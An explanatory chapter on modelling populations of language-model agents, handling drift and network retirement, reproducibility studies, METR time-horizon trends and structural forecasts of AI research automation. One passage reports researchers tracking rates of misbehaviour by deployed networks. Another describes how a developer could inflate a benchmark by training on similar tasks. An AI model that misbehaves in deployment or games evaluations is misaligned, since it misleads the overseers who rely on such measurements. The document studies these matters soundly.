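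Enlarging the population can also change the agents' decisions, because the description they read gets longer. Itkin studied a game in which agents read a list of everyone's opinions and tend to adopt the majority's. The group reaches consensus only if agents are sensitive enough to a small majority. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as the list grew, and Itkin estimates that groups of more than about 900 would fail to agree. Its sensitivity stopped falling when the prompt included a count of the opinions. A formula fitted to groups of 50 that read only the list would not have predicted either effect.

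### Keeping the language model for part of the work

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies only the interaction between agents and still uses a language model for every decision. The agents don't read one another's posts. Instead, one language model keeps a written summary of what the population is doing, and another uses it to write each person's next post. The paper compares the simulated reactions with real reactions to events on Weibo, a Chinese social network. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the gap between simulated and real reactions was 47 per cent smaller than for agents that knew only their own profile and the topic. The summary alone reduced the gap by 33 per cent, and fine-tuning on real posts accounted for the rest.

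Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, instead reduced the number of decisions made by the language model. They simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic and grouped them into "archetypes", such as women of a certain age and income. For each archetype, they asked GPT-3.5 several times whether such a person would go to work and used the answers to estimate a probability. They then drew each resident's decision at random using that probability. About 400 queries were enough to simulate one weekly decision for every resident.

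The mean squared error of the unemployment forecasts was 24.6 with archetypes, 41.1 with fixed rules and 57.0 when each resident had their own language model. But every version that used a language model was limited to 300 queries per step, so the version with a model for each resident could include only 300 residents. Under that limit, a large population mattered more for accuracy than individual answers. The comparison doesn't show that archetypes would be better with equal populations, and Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that archetypes may miss differences between people of the same type.

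*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) goes further and uses one representative agent for all travellers who make the same trip and have similar profiles. The agent stores the share of these travellers who take each route. Every day, a language model reads the travel times and names the routes that should be used more. A fixed rule then shifts the shares towards those routes, by less each day. If two routes have half the travellers each and the model names the first, a step of 0.25 raises that route's share to 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 62.5 per cent. A later step of 0.02 would raise it only from 50 to 51 per cent.

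On three test networks, the shares settled near the equilibrium, where nobody can save time by switching routes. When the language model chose the new shares itself, they kept swinging, except in one version on the largest network. But the shrinking steps force the shares to settle, so this result isn't evidence that real traffic would settle too.

Sun and Li also tested how adding an inferior option changed the choices of simulated travellers. In one setting, 55 per cent took a toll road and the rest took a slower free road. When Sun and Li added a second toll road that was slower and more expensive than the first, almost nobody used it, but the first toll road's share rose to 66 per cent. Shoppers sometimes respond to an inferior option in the same way, which psychologists call the decoy effect. An equation that combined time and money into one cost, fitted to the original two roads, predicted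 no change. Sun and Li claim only that such a disagreement is worth investigating, not that real drivers would behave like the language model.

### Where averaging fails

An average is a poor substitute for agents who respond to particular neighbours. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, news of a party reached 13 by word of mouth. When Itkin let everyone in a surrogate town talk to everyone else, the news reached all 25. When each resident had about six acquaintances, it reached 11.4 on average. The closeness of 11.4 to 13 is only weak support for the surrogate, because Itkin had to guess who knew whom, and the result ranged from 7 to 19 depending on the guess. The finding that news spreads too far without a network is more reliable. For the same reason, Chopra and colleagues averaged people's decisions but still let the virus spread through a network of households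 and workplaces.

An equation for the average also can't represent a divided population, such as one split evenly for and against a proposal.

Long memory causes a different problem, because two agents that see the same thing today may respond differently. Itkin gave DeepSeek a history of conversations and asked how its opinion would change after the latest one. Earlier conversations still had an effect, but it faded beyond the most recent few, so the modeller can add just those to the formula. A formula for an agent that remembers one bad supplier for years would need to include more of its history.

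A sample of decisions may miss rare ones, yet 500 agents who decide every week would make a one-in-10,000 decision two or three times a year. Outside shocks are also easy to miss. Mi and colleagues reproduced the turning points of one rumour better after they added a burst of silent reposts by hand. Extreme outcomes can also depend more on the agents' surroundings than on the agents. In Itkin's simple stock market, fitted traders produced the large price jumps seen in real markets only when prices responded more strongly to trades, a setting that no sample of the traders' decisions could reveal.

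Finally, a small error can grow. If each step of a simulation adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the total after $T$ steps is at most

$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 0.5$, the error never exceeds 0.002. With $L = 1.2$, it could reach 0.19 after 20 steps. The marketplace would be unstable in this way if rising prices led agents to stock up, which would raise prices further. The single-step error is then a fair guide for only about five weeks, however many agents the modeller simulates.

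## Keeping a model valid while its target changes

A formula fitted to an agent's decisions describes the agent as it was when the modeller sampled them. By the time anyone uses the formula, the shop's refund agent may run on a different network, or its customers may complain about different things. Such changes in the target are called drift. There are five kinds, and they affect a model in different ways:

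| Change | Example at the shop | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Silent alteration | The provider changes the network but not its name | The model's numbers become wrong without warning |
| Retirement | The provider withdraws the network | Nobody can sample it again or check old results |
| New training methods | The next network learned by a different method | A trend fitted to earlier networks may not continue |
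| New patterns of use | Customers start sending photos | Old records stop resembling new requests |
| Reactions to the model | Customers learn which days the shop expects to be busy and write on other days | The forecast makes itself wrong |

### Changes behind the same name

Researchers can look for silent changes by repeating the same questions. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly asked four GPT networks over 18 months to predict the band gap of various compounds, a property that affects how well they conduct electricity. The largest departure from a network's average error was 9 per cent for GPT-4, 13 per cent for a fine-tuned network, 19 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 43 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers traced GPT-4o's departure to a change in OpenAI's service on 20 November 2024. The smaller departures may be partly chance, since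 a network can give different answers to the same question.

A researcher can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of a network, but the results may still vary. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no significant long-run drift. But scores rose and fell in a pattern consistent with a daily rhythm that varies by day of the week. These rhythms accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation, and their highest and lowest points were 0.14 apart. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computation when their servers are busy, but they didn't observe the servers, and they tested only one problem.

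The rhythm matters most to someone who collects many answers in a short time. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an average of ten is typically wrong by 0.08 through chance alone. With 1,000 answers the chance error falls to 0.008, but if they all come from one afternoon, the average could still be about 0.07 too high or too low. Spreading the questions over a week largely removes this timing error.

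### Networks that disappear

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested whether language models give consistent answers when asked to identify the structure of a prompt. Sarkar took the measurements from 30 May to 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the hosting service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen networks named in the study, including four of the eight in the main ranking. All fifteen came from this one service, which withdrew the ten on just two dates, so the proportion may be very different elsewhere.

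The withdrawals also made it impossible to investigate a mistake. An earlier version of the study had concluded that networks from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected the study's software, which stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds, but couldn't repeat the original test. Sarkar could still reanalyse other results because the study had kept 293 raw outputs.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 uses of language models in the abstracts of medical research papers. In 42 per cent of them, the provider had already retired the network when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Where there was a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after its retirement.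 Researchers can avoid losing access by using networks with public weights and keeping a copy.

Scientists also seem to be moving on from networks sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, defines a network's lifespan as how long the number of papers using it stays above half its peak. Across the networks studied, lifespans were 23 per cent shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a network released three years after another would last 46 per cent as long. The method might exaggerate the trend because it leaves out networks whose use is still rising, although Trišović reports that the result holds with different minimum ages.

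Retirement is only one reason why old results can't be checked. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's networks and seemed to include everything needed to repeat them. Only five could be run, and none fully reproduced its published results. Missing files and unspecified software versions caused problems slightly more often than retired networks did. Ten of the 18 studies also didn't record the exact version of the network. One of these ten reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of Python programs into other languages, but the repeat runs gave between 46 and 55 per cent. Without the version, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from a change in the network.

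### New patterns of use and the choice of past data

OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations depend on people using the new network much as they used the old one. Williams and colleagues compared how much rates of misbehaviour varied during one network's deployment with how much they changed from one network to the next. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between successive ones, but above the 75th percentile the opposite was true, so the largest changes tended to come with a new network.

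Some of the variation within a deployment may not have come from users, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the network) and made other adjustments during that time. Counts also vary by chance. If a week's sample contains about ten cases of some behaviour, the count typically varies by about three even when the true rate is constant.

Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, partly to allow for seasonal changes, but later concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better. More data reduces chance error, but older data is more out of date. In a simple case, we can calculate the best compromise.

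Suppose the shop's developer reads a random sample of 225 requests each month to estimate the share the agent hands to a person. If the share is about 10 per cent, one month's estimate is typically wrong by 2 percentage points, so its variance $v$ is 4. The true share is rising by $d = 1$ point a month. The developer averages the last $w$ monthly estimates to estimate the current share.

1. The average describes the middle of the window, which was $w/2$ months ago. The share has since risen by $dw/2$, so the squared error from drift is $d^2w^2/4$.
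2. Averaging $w$ months of independent samples reduces the variance to $v/w$.
3. The total squared error is therefore

$\frac{d^2w^2}{4} + \frac{v}{w}$

4. The total is smallest when a slightly longer window would add as much error from drift as it removes from sampling:

$\frac{d^2w}{2} = \frac{v}{w^2} \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \left(\frac{2v}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$

With $v = 4$ and $d = 1$, the best window is the cube root of 8, or two months.

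| Window | Squared error from drift | Squared error from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 2 months | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 months | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 months | 36 | 0.33 | 36.33 |

The squared error is twelve times as large with a whole year of data as with two months. If the share rose by only a quarter of a point a month, the best window would be five months. Reading eight times as many requests each month would shorten the best window from two months to one. The best window for forecasting next month's share is also shorter, about a month and a half, because the share has another month to drift.

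The formula assumes steady drift, so it doesn't apply to sudden changes. Suppose the provider replaced the network three weeks ago and there is no other drift. Using only the three weeks since then gives a squared error of about 5.3. If the replacement raised handovers by 1 point, a two-month window is better, with a squared error of about 2.4. If it raised them by 10 points, the two-month window has a squared error of about 41, and the developer should discard the records from before the replacement.

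A developer who expects the drift to stay steady can fit a straight line instead of taking an average. This removes the error from drift, but the variance at the end of the line is about four times that of an average over the same months. With a year of data, the squared error is about 4 × 4/12 = 1.3, which is better than any average in the table. But if the share stopped rising in the last few months, the line would keep rising.

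### A trend that depends on its starting date

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, fits a line of this kind to AI progress. It estimates each system's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If this horizon doubles every $D$ days, it grows by a factor of $2^{365/D}$ a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three doubling times, depending on where the line starts. The last column applies each one to 320 minutes, the table's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5:

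| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The line from 2019 uses the most data but may miss a recent acceleration. The line from 2024 is more up to date but more sensitive to noise. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* illustrates this noise. It argues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable than GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier, yet the margins of error of their time horizons overlap substantially. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the main contributors to the original research, says that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

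The trend also depends on the tasks. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same AI systems. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported a correction in March that lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier ones by less. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen even the shortest doubling time by only a few days. Later measurements by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute gave doubling times of about four months, or growth of about 8 times a year, though the Institute used a stricter 80 per cent success rate. New measurements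 are becoming harder to get because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the expanded collection has few tasks left that the best systems can't do.

A new training method may explain part of the acceleration. Another forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, connects the acceleration with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The author expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computation. If that is right, a line fitted to the fast years will overestimate later progress. The evidence for this explanation is weak because developers changed many other things in the same years. The acceleration was also hard to see at first. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that on a subset of METR's tasks, the growth rate since 2023 was within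 11 per cent of the rate since 2019.

### When people react to the model

Publishing a measurement can change the thing it measures. A post called *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading systems of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer who trained a network on similar ones, perhaps inadvertently, could raise its measured horizon without making it much better at other work. This isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

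Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship in past data may break down when a government bases a policy on it, because people adapt to the policy. In the online marketplace, the operator might see that agents double their orders after bad news, and respond by banning double orders in those weeks. The agents might then stock up before any news arrives, which a model fitted to their old orders wouldn't predict.

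Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence the outcome they predict. Suppose the price of paper would rise by 2 per cent next month if nobody published a forecast. For every percentage point of the forecast rise, buyers order 2.5 per cent more paper, which in the coin model raises the price by another half a point. If the finance officer publishes a forecast of 2 per cent, the price rises by 3 per cent. If the officer corrects the forecast to 3 per cent in the same situation, the rise is 3.5 per cent. Further corrections bring the forecast closer and closer to 4 per cent, where it comes true:

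$2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$

The forecast is now perfectly accurate, but it has doubled the price rise, which an accuracy test alone wouldn't reveal. If each point of the forecast added more than one point to the price, each correction would be larger than the last and the forecast would never settle.

### A structural model of AI progress

Lucas's critique encouraged economists to build structural models. These represent the causes of people's behaviour, such as their goals and constraints, which economists hope will stay the same when policies change. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a structural model of AI progress called the AI Futures Model. It represents how AI systems could speed up AI research by taking over coding and developing "research taste", or good judgement about which research to do.

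A structural model can predict the effects of changes that haven't happened yet. Suppose time horizons have been growing by a factor of 7 each year, and developers start to expand their computing power at half the previous exponential rate. A trend line still predicts a factor of 7 until new results arrive. If all the growth came from computing power, a structural model predicts $7^{1/2}$, or about 2.6. If half came from algorithms, and they keep improving at the same rate, it predicts $7^{3/4}$, or about 4.3. So the structural model has an advantage only if someone can estimate how much each cause contributes.

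The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One reader found this overwhelming and objected that people have to trust whoever estimated the parameters. The developers replied that some parameters matter much more than others, and that the model's website has sliders for the five most influential and lets users turn off some features. This makes the model easier to explore, but readers still have to judge whether the estimates are reasonable.

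Critics of the group's forecasting also complain that many estimates come from intuition, which nobody else can reproduce. The forecasters answer that a forecast can't include every important factor without relying on intuition, and that publishing the estimates is more transparent than giving a date with a vague justification. This is a good argument for publishing the model, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

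METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a version with only 8 parameters. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The paper calls it more understandable and robust than the larger model, and it is certainly easier to follow. It also predicts very rapid progress without assuming full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the larger model's most speculative features. But nobody can check either model's long-range forecasts yet, and both could be wrong about the same things.

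A single assumption can still make a big difference. In the forum discussion of *A simpler AI timelines model*, one participant calculates that coding would be almost fully automated when time horizons reach 14 years of human work, and contrasts this with another participant's median estimate of 125 years. The two figures are 3.2 doublings apart, which would take about nine months at METR's fastest rate and 20 months at its slowest. Forecasters who use a structural model may therefore still have to decide where to start the trend.

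### Refitting a simple model or relying on a mechanism

Defenders of simple models are largely right that they are easy to refit. A straight line has only two numbers to update, although the new measurements may be expensive. In a model with 33 parameters, a few new measurements can't determine most of the values, so the modeller has to rely on judgement again. But refitting a line doesn't show why the old one failed or whether the new one will fail for the same reason.

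A model of the mechanism stays valid only through changes that leave the mechanism intact. The program with three rules stayed valid when the refund period became shorter, but its rules will be wrong if the provider replaces the network with one that also considers how often a customer has complained before. A detailed model of the mechanism may then take longer to repair than a simple average.

A simple estimate from recent data is the better choice for the monthly staffing plan, because the developer can soon see when it goes wrong. A manager who wants to predict the effects of a new refund policy has no data from that policy to fit an estimate to, and so needs a model of how the agent and its customers make decisions.

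### A procedure for keeping a model up to date

1. **Record what the model describes.** Write down the network's exact version, its instructions and tools, and the dates and times of the measurements. Keep the raw outputs as well as the averages, as Sarkar advises. If the method changes, keep the old and new results apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page, does this for its two collections of tasks.

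2. **Decide in advance when the model expires.** The shop's staffing forecast might expire when the provider announces a new version or a retirement date, when more than 5 per cent of requests include a photo, or when the forecast has been wrong by more than 4 points for two months in a row. It should also expire if the shop publishes it and customers start to react. A trend in test results should expire when the best systems can do nearly all the tasks.

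3. **Test the target again at regular intervals.** Each month, the developer can give the agent a fixed set of old requests and also check a fresh sample. If its decisions on the old requests change by more than chance, the network, its instructions or its software has probably changed. If only the fresh results change, the customers probably have. The fresh sample must be large enough to show a change that matters. With 225 requests a month, the results for two months typically differ by 2.8 points through chance alone, which could easily hide a 2-point change. Reducing the chance difference to 1 point takes 1,800 requests each time, nearly two months' worth for a shop that receives 1,000 a month.

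4. **Refit first, then rebuild if that fails.** The developer can update the model's numbers using a suitable window of recent data and test it on the following month. If the error is still too large, or the numbers keep having to move in the same direction, the model probably lacks a feature that now matters. The developer should then go back to the list of candidate features.

5. **Compare the old and new networks before the old one disappears.** METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 AI systems on the new tasks, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so its line from 2019 has to combine results from two collections. The shop can avoid such a gap by giving both networks the same requests while it still has access to both. If the old network hands over 10 per cent of them and the new one 14 per cent, the developer knows that the replacement itself adds about 4 points, and can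 allow for this when using the old records to forecast the Christmas rush.
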